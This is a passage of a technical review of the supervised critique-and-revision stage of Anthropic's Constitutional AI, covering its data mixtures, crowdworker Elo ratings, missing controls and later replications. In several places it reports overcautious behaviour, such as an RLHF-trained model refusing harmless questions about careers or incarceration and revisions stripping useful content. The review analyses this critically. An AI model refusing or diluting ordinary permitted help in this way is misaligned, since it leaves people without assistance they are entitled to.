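# Fine-tuning on self-revised responses before reinforcement learning: effects on behavior and on later training

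## The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful answers, using a short list of written principles, the "constitution", instead of human labels of which answers are harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). In the supervised stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticizes its answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices help supply the reward for further training.

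The second stage of Constitutional AI gets most of the attention. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that the method owes its reputation largely to the comparison data. But the supervised stage is simpler to run, because it needs no reward and no reinforcement learning code, and it yields a working assistant, the SL-CAI model. How harmless that model is, how much helpfulness it loses, and whether reinforcement learning goes better from there than from some other starting model are separate questions, and the answers all depend on the details of the recipe.

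### Training terms

A language model begins as a predictor of text. In pre-training, the developer runs it over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its parameters, θ, so that it gives more probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Training minimizes the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here xₜ is the t-th token of a text, P_θ is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it, and E is the average over the dataset. A token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The resulting pre-trained model does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, such a model may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals.

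Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on a much smaller set of example conversations, from which the model learns the form and manner of an assistant's answers. Developers now usually compute the loss only on the answers, leaving out the user's words. This trains the model to imitate every example answer, since nothing in the loss marks one as bad or as worse than another.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a preference model learns from their choices to give any answer a score, r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1+e^(r_B − r_A)). The assistant then generates answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

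Anthropic had used this procedure earlier the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which collected two sets of comparisons. Some crowdworkers asked the models for ordinary help and chose the more helpful of two answers. Others wrote red-team prompts, which try to elicit harmful answers, and chose the *more harmful* answer. Training on the helpfulness choices alone gives a helpful-only model, and training on both sets gives a helpful and harmless (HH) model.

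The HH models often responded to sensitive subjects evasively, refusing to engage without explaining why, and fixing this was one of the motives for Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues blamed their data. A bare refusal is easy to learn and scores well on red-team prompts, and because crowdworkers had always picked the worse answer, the models learned what to avoid but not how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that would explain the problem and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". The supervised stage can be read as a way to produce the examples of such replies that the data lacked.

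Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a model makes some or all of the comparisons between responses. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent.

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Strictly, they must come from its exact current version, but Lambert notes that in work on preference training the term also covers answers from the checkpoint where that training began. Answers from any other model are off-policy.

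### From a harmful answer to a training example

The supervised stage starts with a helpful-only model. The largest one used had 52 billion parameters. A helpful-only model is suitable because it follows instructions, including instructions to criticize its own responses, and because it complies with harmful requests, which produces harmful responses to correct.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the steps with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The helpful-only model agrees and recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then append a fixed critique request, asking for specific ways the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes in its critique that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then add a revision request, which tells the model to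 rewrite the answer without any such content. In its new answer, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions the risk of legal trouble.

In the last step, the researchers drop the first answer, the critique and both requests, and pair the user's original question with the revised response to make a fine-tuning example. The model therefore trains on an acceptable reply without the harmful draft or the reasoning used to revise it.

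Each principle consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, which they say they chose ad hoc. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others are narrower, covering misogyny, advice that might assist a crime, whether the answer suits young children, and whether it sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist would say. The procedure draws a principle at random at each step. A revised response has the same format as a first answer, so it can be critiqued and revised again, and the researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt. The model sometimes produced a critique where a revision belonged. To prevent this, they placed a few worked examples of critiques and revisions before the conversation.

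A second example, from the paper's appendix, shows all four rounds of critique and revision. The user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the helpful-only model suggests small items and busy hours. The first revision advises against theft and points to food banks and assistance programs. The second critique calls this answer perfect, so the second revision barely changes it. The third revision condemns theft more strongly. The fourth critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle about children had been drawn for that round, and the fourth revision no longer mentions the law. This last version seems no better than the first revision, and mostly reflects which principle was drawn.

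### What went into the fine-tuning

Bai and colleagues had 42,496 human-written red-team prompts. They generated another 140,335 by showing a pre-trained model a few examples and sampling more, for a total of 182,831. Four revisions per prompt gave 731,324 revised responses.

The revised responses all answer harmful requests, so to preserve helpfulness, the researchers added 135,296 ordinary human-written prompts, each with two unrevised answers from the helpful-only model. These 270,592 examples make up about 27% of the mixture.

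The 27% assumes that all four revisions of each prompt went into training, and on this the paper contradicts itself. In their overview Bai and colleagues write of fine-tuning on the "final revised responses". In their account of the method they write of revisions "from all revisional steps". The two readings give quite different mixtures:

| | All four revisions | Final revision only |
|---|---|---|
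| Revised responses | 731,324 | 182,831 |
| Ordinary helpful answers | 270,592 | 270,592 |
| Total examples | 1,001,916 | 453,423 |
| Share that preserves helpfulness | 27% | 60% |

The first reading, in which the dataset includes the revisions from every step, is probably right. Bai and colleagues also trained a series of SL-CAI models, each on revisions up to and including the first, second, third or fourth, and that description only makes sense if revisions accumulate. Lambert's textbook, however, describes the method as using only the final revision, and a team that followed his account would build a dataset made up mostly of helpful answers. Any comparison of how much the stage reduces helpfulness has to account for the proportion of helpful answers to revisions.

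Even on the first reading, 27% only roughly measures how much the helpfulness examples count in training. The loss adds up over tokens, so long helpful answers count for more than short refusals. And when the four revisions for a prompt are near-copies, as the first two were in the grocery example, the red-team data contains less distinct material than its 731,324 examples suggest.

### Which model learns

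A second inconsistency concerns which model was fine-tuned. In the methods section, Bai and colleagues specify that they fine-tuned a *pre-trained* model, and they italicize the word. But in the abstract they write that they "finetune the original model" on the revised responses, which a reader would naturally take to mean the helpful-only model that wrote the answers.

NVIDIA's *Constitutional AI*, a tutorial for reproducing the method with open models, has the same mismatch. Its introduction repeats the phrase about the original model, but its commands generate the revisions with the assistant Mistral-7B-Instruct and fine-tune Mistral-7B, the pre-trained model that assistant is based on.

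The SL-CAI model is therefore a pre-trained model that learned to be an assistant from up to a million samples of the helpful-only model's output, not the helpful-only model with its harmful tendencies removed. It did not go through RLHF itself. Because it learned to be helpful by imitating the helpful-only model, some loss of helpfulness is to be expected, and crowdworkers did rate it as less helpful. "Self-revised" is a loose description, because one model revises the responses and a different model trains on them, so the responses are off-policy data for the model being trained.

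### Settings

The researchers sampled all first answers, critiques and revisions at temperature 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens and make the output less varied.

Fine-tuning ran for one epoch, a single pass through the data, in batches of 1,024 sequences. If each example fills one sequence, that is roughly 980 parameter updates, or about 440 if only final revisions were used. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant at half the pre-training rate.

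A fine-tuning learning rate of half the pre-training rate is high by current standards. Lambert gives the usual fine-tuning rate as 10 to 100 times lower than the pre-training rate. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak rate fell from 3×10⁻⁴ in pre-training to 1×10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning, a factor of thirty. NVIDIA changes several of the original settings. It uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 128, and it generates revisions by always taking the most likely token instead of sampling at temperature 1. These differences don't make a replication wrong, but a weaker or stronger effect in a newer experiment may come largely from the settings rather than the revised responses.

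### The reinforcement learning stage

After the supervised stage, the SL-CAI model generates a pair of answers to each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. A second model, usually a pre-trained one, is given each pair with one of 16 further principles and a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. The probabilities it assigns to options A and B become the label. (In a variant, a helpful-only model writes out its reasoning before choosing. This made its choices overconfident, so the researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.) These comparisons cover only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a preference model, so the feedback used in this version of RLAIF is partly human. Reinforcement learning against that preference model starts from the SL-CAI model and produces the RL-CAI model. It uses the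 same prompts plus another 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 requests for help, all model-generated. Bai and colleagues put the supervised stage first mainly to reduce the exploration needed during reinforcement learning.

### Earlier training on refinements

Earlier methods had also fine-tuned models on improved versions of the kind of output they produce. Bai and colleagues describe several of these methods as "very similar" to their supervised stage, including the one in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), in which people wrote the criticism.

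The task was to summarize Reddit posts. InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote a first summary, and a person wrote feedback on it. InstructGPT then used the feedback to write 20 refinements. The researchers used an automatic similarity measure to select the refinement closest in meaning to the feedback, and they fine-tuned GPT-3, the plain pre-trained model, on the selected refinements. OpenAI did not yet let outsiders fine-tune InstructGPT, so here too one model wrote the improved text and a less trained model learned from it.

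A model fine-tuned on refinements based on only 100 pieces of feedback wrote summaries that won 51% of comparisons against summaries by the posts' own authors. A model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts won 44%. When the two models were compared directly, the one trained on refinements won 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. This result is only suggestive, and Scheurer and colleagues planned larger evaluations to confirm it.

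They also found that larger models revise better. They asked models of several sizes to delete particular offensive words from a sentence and checked for an exact match. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, the version with about 6.7 billion succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the smaller ones about 1%. In 2022, only the largest models could revise on request to any useful degree. Much smaller models follow instructions far better now, but replications on small open models still run the risk that the supervised stage will teach a poor reviser's mistakes.

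Constitutional AI replaces human comments with criticism prompted by a principle. It also drops the selection step, so the model is fine-tuned on good and bad revisions alike. The method therefore depends on the model's ability to improve a text without human comments. The larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), offers some evidence that models can do this, again for summaries. Refinements that used human feedback had a win rate of 63.9%, compared with 59.4% for refinements without any feedback. Choosing the best of five refinements with feedback raised the win rate to 69.1%, so selection, which Constitutional AI omits, added more than the feedback did.

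### Elo scores

Bai and colleagues report their human ratings as Elo scores, a system that began in chess. They had explained the procedure in their April paper. A crowdworker chats with two models at once, sees one answer from each at every turn and picks the better. The researchers then fit a score to each model so that the differences between scores reproduce the win rates as closely as possible. If one model leads another by d points, it should win this share of comparisons:

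1/(1+10^(−d/400))

Equal scores mean winning 50% of comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64%, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the same result if one subtracts the scores in the opposite order.

Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 in one study can't be compared with a score of 150 in another. The formula is the same as the one for preference models but on a different scale, with one unit of preference-model score corresponding to about 174 Elo points. Helpfulness and harmlessness have separate Elo scores, which come from separate conversations. The scores measure how often people prefer a model, not how much better its answers are, so a model whose replies are always slightly better will build up a very large lead.

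## Human ratings of the fine-tuned model in the original study

To rate their models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers start a new conversation with each pair of models instead of grading a fixed set of answers. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots. (A snapshot is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training, so one training run can supply several.)

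In the April study, Bai and colleagues added the worker's chosen answer to the conversation, and both models continued from there. If the December tests worked the same way, then from the second turn on each model was often continuing a conversation that contained the other's answers. The SL-CAI model could be responding after a flat refusal from the HH model, and the HH model after a careful explanation from the SL-CAI model. This would probably make the models look more alike than they are. Workers would also not have been rating whole conversations with the SL-CAI model alone.

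The raters' choices were noisy too. On a sample of about 320 comparisons from the April data, Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Random choices pull every win rate toward 50%, which shrinks the Elo gaps. If a model's true lead is 200 points but workers choose at random a third of the time, the measured lead is about 125 points. The harmlessness task also required workers to provoke harmful answers and then favor the model that behaved better. In early versions of the April experiment, some workers found this combination confusing, and errors were common. For the December tests, the researchers hired different workers through the company Surge AI, and they report no agreement rate for them.

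### Where the SL-CAI model ranked

Crowdworkers found the SL-CAI model less helpful than both the helpful-only model and the HH model. They found it more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the HH model. It scored higher than the pre-trained model on both measures, though Bai and colleagues report this comparison only for the 52-billion-parameter models. The RL-CAI model was significantly more harmless than the SL-CAI model and both RLHF models.

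Raters scored the HH model above the SL-CAI model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Based on these ratings, a developer who already had human labels for harmlessness had no reason to replace RLHF with the supervised stage alone. In its April 2023 policy summary, Anthropic claims an improvement over RLHF in both qualities, but the claim refers to the models that went on to reinforcement learning.

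Bai and colleagues plot the Elo scores without printing them. The education company DeepLearning.AI gives approximate values for three of the models in *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, probably read off a chart:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RL-CAI model | 120 | 110 |
| HH model | 0 | 100 |
| Helpful-only model | −50 | 145 |

This list doesn't include the SL-CAI model, but its rank puts its harmlessness score between −50 and 0. It therefore leads the helpful-only model by at most 50 points, which corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons. That is a small gain for a model trained on as many as 731,324 revised responses, though the instructions to the raters, discussed below, may partly explain why.

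A rough calculation suggests that the harmlessness ranking is unreliable. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot took part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons, and the standard error on the difference between two snapshots would be about 19 Elo points. The error could be up to twice as large, because a conversation typically supplies about four comparisons and one worker's choices within a conversation are not independent. The SL-CAI model's score falls between those of the helpful-only and HH models, which are 50 points apart, so it is within 25 points of at least one of them. At this model size, noise could therefore easily explain its ranking relative to at least one of the two. The order would be more believable if it held at several model sizes.

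The published scores also suggest roughly how much helpfulness the SL-CAI model lost. Bai and colleagues set the SL-CAI model's scores to zero when they plot scores over the course of reinforcement learning. If DeepLearning.AI's figures use the same scale, the SL-CAI model was about level with the HH model on harmlessness and 100 points behind it on helpfulness. Raters comparing helpfulness would then have preferred the HH model to the SL-CAI model 64% of the time, and the helpful-only model to the SL-CAI model 70% of the time. Because the shared scale is an assumption, these estimates are best treated as a guess at the order of magnitude.

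Bai and colleagues also plot the ratings against model size but don't describe the trend in their text. According to an unsigned technical review posted on a personal blog in March 2026, the chart shows that every kind of model became more helpful with size, and that the RL-CAI models became much more harmless while the SL-CAI models improved only modestly on harmlessness. One anonymous reading of a chart is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because Bai and colleagues found that larger models are much better at identifying harmful answers, and reinforcement learning uses that ability directly as a source of reward. If this reading is right, the supervised stage accounts for a smaller share of the total gain in harmlessness in larger models.

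### The instruction about evasive answers

When two answers were equally harmless, the raters had to prefer the one that engaged with the subject and explained any objection over the one that evaded it. This rule strongly affects what the harmlessness scores mean. In earlier tests, Bai and colleagues had asked only for the more harmless answer.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for the best career path for a woman. The HH model replied that it was unable to respond, while a helpful-only model would presumably give ordinary career advice. Neither answer is harmful, so the helpful-only model wins this comparison under the new rule, whereas the refusal was at least as safe a choice under the old one. If the worker instead asks for help with a crime, the helpful-only model complies, the HH model refuses, and the HH model wins under either rule. The new rule therefore makes the HH model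 lose more comparisons on sensitive but innocent questions and changes little elsewhere, which narrows the gap between the two RLHF models.

The gap was much smaller than in the April study, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the instruction is the reason. They are probably right, but other things changed as well. The earlier raters came from the platforms MTurk and Upwork, and the pre-trained models had since improved. The earlier RLHF runs had also started from "context-distilled" models, which were first trained to behave as if a prompt full of good example conversations preceded every request, while the new runs started from plain pre-trained models. Having the same workers rate the same snapshots under both rules would have isolated the effect of the instruction.

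The rule put the HH model at a particular disadvantage. Its preference model had learned from labels collected under the old instructions, which rewarded evasion, but raters then judged the HH model under instructions that penalized evasion. Bai and colleagues saw the HH model's harmlessness score fall late in training, and they suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. Comparing the SL-CAI and HH models therefore isn't a fair test of self-revision against human feedback in general. An HH model trained on new labels from workers who rewarded thoughtful refusals might have done considerably better.

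The SL-CAI model ranked below the HH model even though the rule should have favored it. It had learned from revised responses that rarely evaded the subject, so it should have won most of the ties. Unless the result is noise, the most likely explanation is that it gave plainly harmful answers more often than the HH model, often enough to outweigh its advantage in ties. The gap would probably have been wider under the old rule.

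The scores reflect how responses are written as well as how safe they are. When Bai and colleagues read sample answers, they judged the RL-CAI model (the variant whose feedback model reasons in writing) "similarly harmless" to the HH model and much less evasive. Crowdworkers, however, gave the RL-CAI models a clear lead on harmlessness, about 120 Elo points or a 67% win rate by DeepLearning.AI's figures. If the researchers' impression is correct, much of that lead came from the RL-CAI models' better explanations. The difference in harmlessness score between the SL-CAI and RL-CAI models may likewise reflect both fewer harmful answers and better-written refusals, and the Elo scores cannot separate the two.

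Elo scores are only relative, so a model can have the highest score and still comply with many harmful requests. Bai and colleagues measured the absolute harmfulness of answers with a separate scoring model, which they applied to the reinforcement learning runs.

### The missing control

Measuring the effect of the revised responses requires comparing two models whose training differs only in those responses, and the study includes no such pair.

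| SL-CAI compared with | Result for SL-CAI | Other differences in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | More helpful, more harmless | SL-CAI also imitated 270,592 ordinary helpful answers |
| Helpful-only model | Less helpful, more harmless | The helpful-only model went through RLHF, and SL-CAI did not |
| HH model | Less helpful, less harmless | The HH model went through RLHF with human labels for both qualities |

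The fine-tuned model's win over the pre-trained model is the least informative result, and Bai and colleagues describe it as expected. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a quarter of a million helpful answers would make it far more helpful even without any revised responses. Some of the gain in harmlessness may also come from those helpful answers. A pre-trained model may well continue a provocative conversation in the same hostile tone, while a model that has learned an assistant's polite tone may not.

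The helpfulness gap between the SL-CAI model and the RLHF models is harder to interpret. Training on hundreds of thousands of cautious answers may have made the SL-CAI model less willing or less able to help with ordinary requests, which would be a drawback of the revisions. But the SL-CAI model also never went through reinforcement learning, which directly rewards the kind of answers that crowdworkers like. In the April study, Bai and colleagues noted that workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. A model trained against a preference model can learn to produce features that workers like and score well for them, while a model that imitates another model's answers learns them only indirectly.

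The sampling method may have widened the gap further. In April the researchers stopped using top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, because the RLHF models got better ratings without it. Reinforcement learning typically narrows a model's range of answers, so an RLHF model has fewer bad answers to sample. A model trained only by imitation, such as the SL-CAI model, keeps a wider range, so excluding unlikely tokens might have helped it. If the December tests kept the April setting, they used one chosen to suit the RLHF models that the SL-CAI model was compared with.

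*Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* suggests a different reason for the helpful-only model's high helpfulness score, namely that it "responded more helpfully to harmful prompts". This does not fit the design very well, because workers sought ordinary help in the helpfulness conversations and should have made few harmful requests. Excessive caution with harmless requests would better explain the HH model's lower score, and it could have lowered the SL-CAI model's score too.

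The SL-CAI model's lead over the helpful-only model on harmlessness has more than one possible cause. Bai and colleagues suspect that RLHF for helpfulness makes a model increasingly willing to assist with dangerous tasks. The SL-CAI model skipped that training, so it might have been somewhat less compliant even without revised responses. It did learn to imitate the helpful-only model's answers, but only those to ordinary requests. The revisions very likely had some effect, since they differ sharply from the first drafts, but it is unclear how much of the lead they account for.

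Fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on the 270,592 helpful answers alone would have separated these effects. Comparing the result with the helpful-only model would show what a model loses by imitating an RLHF model instead of going through RLHF. Comparing it with the SL-CAI model would show how much the revised responses add to harmlessness and take away from helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report no such model, so the size of each effect is unknown.

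That control's training data would include no red-team prompts, so a difference in ratings could come from the revisions or from the mere presence of harmful requests. A stricter control would also train on the red-team prompts, paired with the helpful-only model's original, unrevised answers. Comparing its ratings with those of an SL-CAI model would isolate the effect of revising, provided both had the same amount of training. Such a control would have been the natural start of the series of SL-CAI models that Bai and colleagues trained on one to four revisions, with more examples for each added revision. But the series began at the first revision, and they published no human ratings that compare its members.

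### Evasive responses

Bai and colleagues set out to eliminate evasiveness, and they write that the RL-CAI model is "virtually never evasive". They say only that the revised responses from the supervised stage were rarely evasive. This describes the training data, not the model trained on it, and they base it on their own reading of examples and give no count.

The sample answers in the paper come from the HH and RL-CAI models, so they don't show how the SL-CAI model responds. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the HH model said it could not respond to this content, while the RL-CAI model discussed racial bias in policing and sentencing. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the HH model again declined, while the RL-CAI model objected to the wording and then discussed housing and support services. The HH model was not always evasive, since it gave a direct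 answer to a person whose husband hits her and pointed her to a domestic violence hotline.

The SL-CAI model should also be fairly unevasive, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the form of its examples. Why the revised responses were unevasive is less obvious. None of the 16 principles for the supervised stage mentions evasion or requires the model to explain a refusal. Some call for addressing harmful assumptions politely or answering like a caring friend, which encourages engagement, but another calls for a "less controversial" answer, which could just as well encourage a bland one. The revisions were probably unevasive largely because a helpful-only model wrote them. Such a model has had no training that rewards refusal, so when it has to remove the harm from an answer, it tends to put something useful in its place, like the food banks in the grocery store example. The worked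 examples of revisions in its prompt may have had the same effect. If this explanation is correct, a team that uses an ordinary safety-trained chat model as the reviser could follow the same principles and get far more evasive revisions.

Reinforcement learning may then have changed the style of the answers again. Several of the principles for that stage warn against preachy, accusatory or condescending responses, which the principles for the supervised stage never mention. Bai and colleagues also found that too much reinforcement learning produced a new fault, in which the model told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most red-team prompts. The RL-CAI model's style is therefore a poor guide to the SL-CAI model's. Counting how often the SL-CAI model refused red-team prompts without explanation would have taken little work and shown how much of the reduction in evasiveness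 came before reinforcement learning.

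## Automated scores of the revised responses

Bai and colleagues published more measurements of the revised responses than of the model fine-tuned on them. They used 52-billion-parameter preference models, trained only on human choices, to score the helpful-only model's first answers and each of the four revisions. These scores come before fine-tuning, so they measure the examples that a model will later imitate. They predict the SL-CAI model's behavior only to the extent that it learns to imitate those examples.

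### Scores over four revisions

The researchers scored the responses with three preference models, one trained on harmlessness comparisons, one on helpfulness comparisons and one on both. The harmlessness score and the combined score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell.

The researchers got a different impression of the later rounds when they read samples. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and further revisions made only minor improvements. In the grocery store example, the first revision suggests food banks and assistance programs, and that suggestion stays almost word for word through the other three rounds. The later rounds mostly adjust the wording around it, such as adding a plea not to commit a crime and then removing it. None of the four versions would help anyone steal, so if a preference model scored the fourth well above the first,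 the difference would be due to tone.

On other tasks, the gains from repeated revision soon level off. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that a model revising its own answers on a question-answering benchmark improves almost nothing after the first pass. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality stopped improving after about three rounds. Neither paper tested harmlessness, but both give reason to ask whether the steady rise in scores over four revisions reflects better answers or a quirk of the scorer.

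### Why high scores are less reliable

In the April study, Bai and colleagues found that differences between preference-model scores predicted people's choices accurately across the full data. But when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, the preference models picked the answer people preferred less often as the threshold rose. This is partly because two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, so a small error reverses their order. Good answers are also harder to tell apart, and the training data had few of them. One preference model was right on 74% of comparisons between answers from early models but only 67% of those from the latest, best-trained models. For this reason, Bai and colleagues say in the December paper that readers should take the rising scores "with a grain of salt."

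The shortage of good answers was worse in the harmlessness data. Each conversation had continued from the more harmful answer, so the conversations deteriorated as they went on. The preference models therefore had the least data on thoughtful refusals several turns into a conversation, and revised responses are often refusals of this kind. The old labels probably also favored evasive answers, so a harmlessness scorer trained on them might give a revision a higher score just because it contains less.

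These problems mostly affect the scores of the later revisions. The change from advice on stealing to advice on food banks is large and easy to judge, so the gain from the first revision is probably real. The later gains are measured by comparing two acceptable answers, where the scorer is least reliable.

The scores should be fairly safe from overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising a proxy reward lowers the true one. Overoptimization requires a process that pushes responses toward high scores. The model that wrote the revisions wasn't trained on harmlessness scores, and the researchers didn't select revisions by score, so nothing pushed the revisions toward responses that the harmlessness scorer rates too highly.

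### How many revisions are still harmful

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) counted how many revised responses from newer models remained harmful, which a rising average doesn't show. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts, without fine-tuning, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer contained harmful content. They also tried a single round in which the critique request quoted articles of the French penal code that matched the prompt's topic.

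| Model that answers and revises | Harmful first answers | Harmful after four ordinary rounds | Harmful after one round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Four rounds removed most of the harm, but a team that fine-tuned on the Mistral revisions would still be training on almost 300 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, or more than 400 according to a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Delage and colleagues chose unusually difficult prompts because Gemini already refused the blunter requests in older red-team collections, so the share of harmful answers in Anthropic's data may have been lower. The single round with legal articles did better than four ordinary rounds, which suggests that a relevant principle helps more than extra rounds. But the revision request in that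 round was also stricter and ruled out harmful content even in fiction.

### The helpfulness cost in the revisions

Part of the fall in the helpfulness score reflects the gain in harmlessness, which makes the fall less concerning. All the scored answers respond to red-team prompts, so a first answer that explains how to steal does what the user asked, and the revision does not. In the April study, Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, which means they tended to give the higher score to the answer that crowdworkers had marked as more harmful.

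The first answers also had an advantage on this measure. They came from the helpful-only model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to score well on a helpfulness preference model, probably one built from the same human choices. Because that training had raised their scores, almost any rewriting would lower them.

Even so, the revisions have a drawback for fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate all of them. It is meant to learn to withhold help with crimes, but when a request is merely sensitive, or a revision removes something harmless, it learns to give less help without becoming safer. The fourth grocery revision is a small example. To suit young children, it leaves out the true and useful point that theft is illegal, although nothing suggests that a child was asking.

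The researchers scored no ordinary requests, so the scores don't show how much of this caution spreads to them. The mixture included unrevised helpful answers to prevent such spreading, and the human ratings of the SL-CAI model are better evidence of whether this worked.

The rising combined score may not show that the gain in harmlessness outweighed the loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had suggested in April that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data may first classify the prompt and then score the answer by the standard for that kind of prompt. If so, the combined score on red-team prompts mostly repeats the harmlessness score and doesn't measure the trade-off between the two qualities.

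### Revising without a critique

Bai and colleagues also tested a shorter procedure that skips the critique and asks directly for a revision. They scored both sets of revisions with the same harmlessness preference model. For small models, the critiqued revisions generally scored higher. For large models, the main text reports no noticeable difference, while the plot's caption says that critiqued revisions always scored slightly higher.

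Even the 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The third grocery critique, for instance, includes a request to point out that theft is illegal, which the answer had just done. The critique requests encourage such errors, because several call for the "strongest argument" that something is wrong, and others call for the specific ways in which the answer is harmful, which presupposes that it is. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that the prompts had to be reworded to stop models from flagging and changing harmless answers.

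A good revision can follow a bad critique because the revision request already lists what to remove. A large model can presumably find the harm from that list alone, while a small one benefits from having the critique describe it. The small-model result is less certain than the large-model one, because almost all the human comparisons behind the preference models involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues noted in April that answers from much smaller models tend to fall outside the range those comparisons cover.

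Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had found nearly the reverse pattern for summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their small models barely improved summaries, with or without a critique. Their large models improved them, but critiques beat direct revision only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the best. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A useful critique of a summary has to identify a particular error or omission, which small models can't do reliably. For a response to a red-team prompt, the critique "this answer is harmful" is usually true and gives the reviser most of what it needs.

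In both of these studies the same model wrote the critique and the revision, so neither can distinguish the effect of a weak critic from that of a weak reviser. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the sizes of the critic and the reviser independently, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks unrelated to safety, such as meeting planning and logic puzzles. When the largest model revised, using critiques from the smallest model beat revising without a critique by about 5 to 10 percentage points on four of the tasks, even though many critiques were misleading. On the logic puzzles, 36% of the smallest model's critiques and 30% of the largest model's were misleading. In the harmlessness test, critiques did not help a large reviser, perhaps because a plan for theft is easier to notice than a scheduling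 error.

The size of the reviser mattered far more than the size of the critic. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revisions were worse on average than the first answers. Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures by the smallest reviser and found that in 41 of them the critique was not misleading, but the reviser damaged parts of the answer that were already correct. The main risk in repeating the supervised stage with a small model is therefore that it will revise badly. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) attributes its trouble in fine-tuning to the poor quality of an 8-billion-parameter model's revisions.

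Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments anyway, because critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent and may help it find subtler harms. They discarded the critiques before fine-tuning, so the transparency benefits researchers who inspect the dataset, not people who use the SL-CAI model.

### The number of principles

A third test varied how many principles the procedure could draw from. More principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores.

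This is roughly what one would expect when principles are drawn at random. In a single round, the average score with a pool of principles is the average of the scores each principle achieves alone. If the principles work about equally well, and many of the 16 are near-duplicates, enlarging the pool doesn't change that average. A larger pool could still have helped over several rounds, because one principle could catch what another missed, but the scores show no such benefit.

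Bai and colleagues also argue for using many principles on the grounds that this makes the revised responses more diverse and so helps exploration in reinforcement learning. It is unclear how well they established this. In the plot's caption they write that they "have found" that more principles increase diversity, but in the main text they write that they expect this and did not study it quantitatively. The caption is probably based on an impression from reading samples. They could have checked the effect on diversity simply by counting repeated phrases in revisions made with one principle and with sixteen.

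### From revised responses to a trained model

The experiment that could have connected these scores to behavior was the series of models trained on one to four rounds of revisions, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4. If the helpful answers stayed the same throughout, the mixtures were:

| Model | Revised responses | Total examples | Share of helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-CAI-1 | 182,831 | 453,423 | 60% |
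| SL-CAI-2 | 365,662 | 636,254 | 43% |
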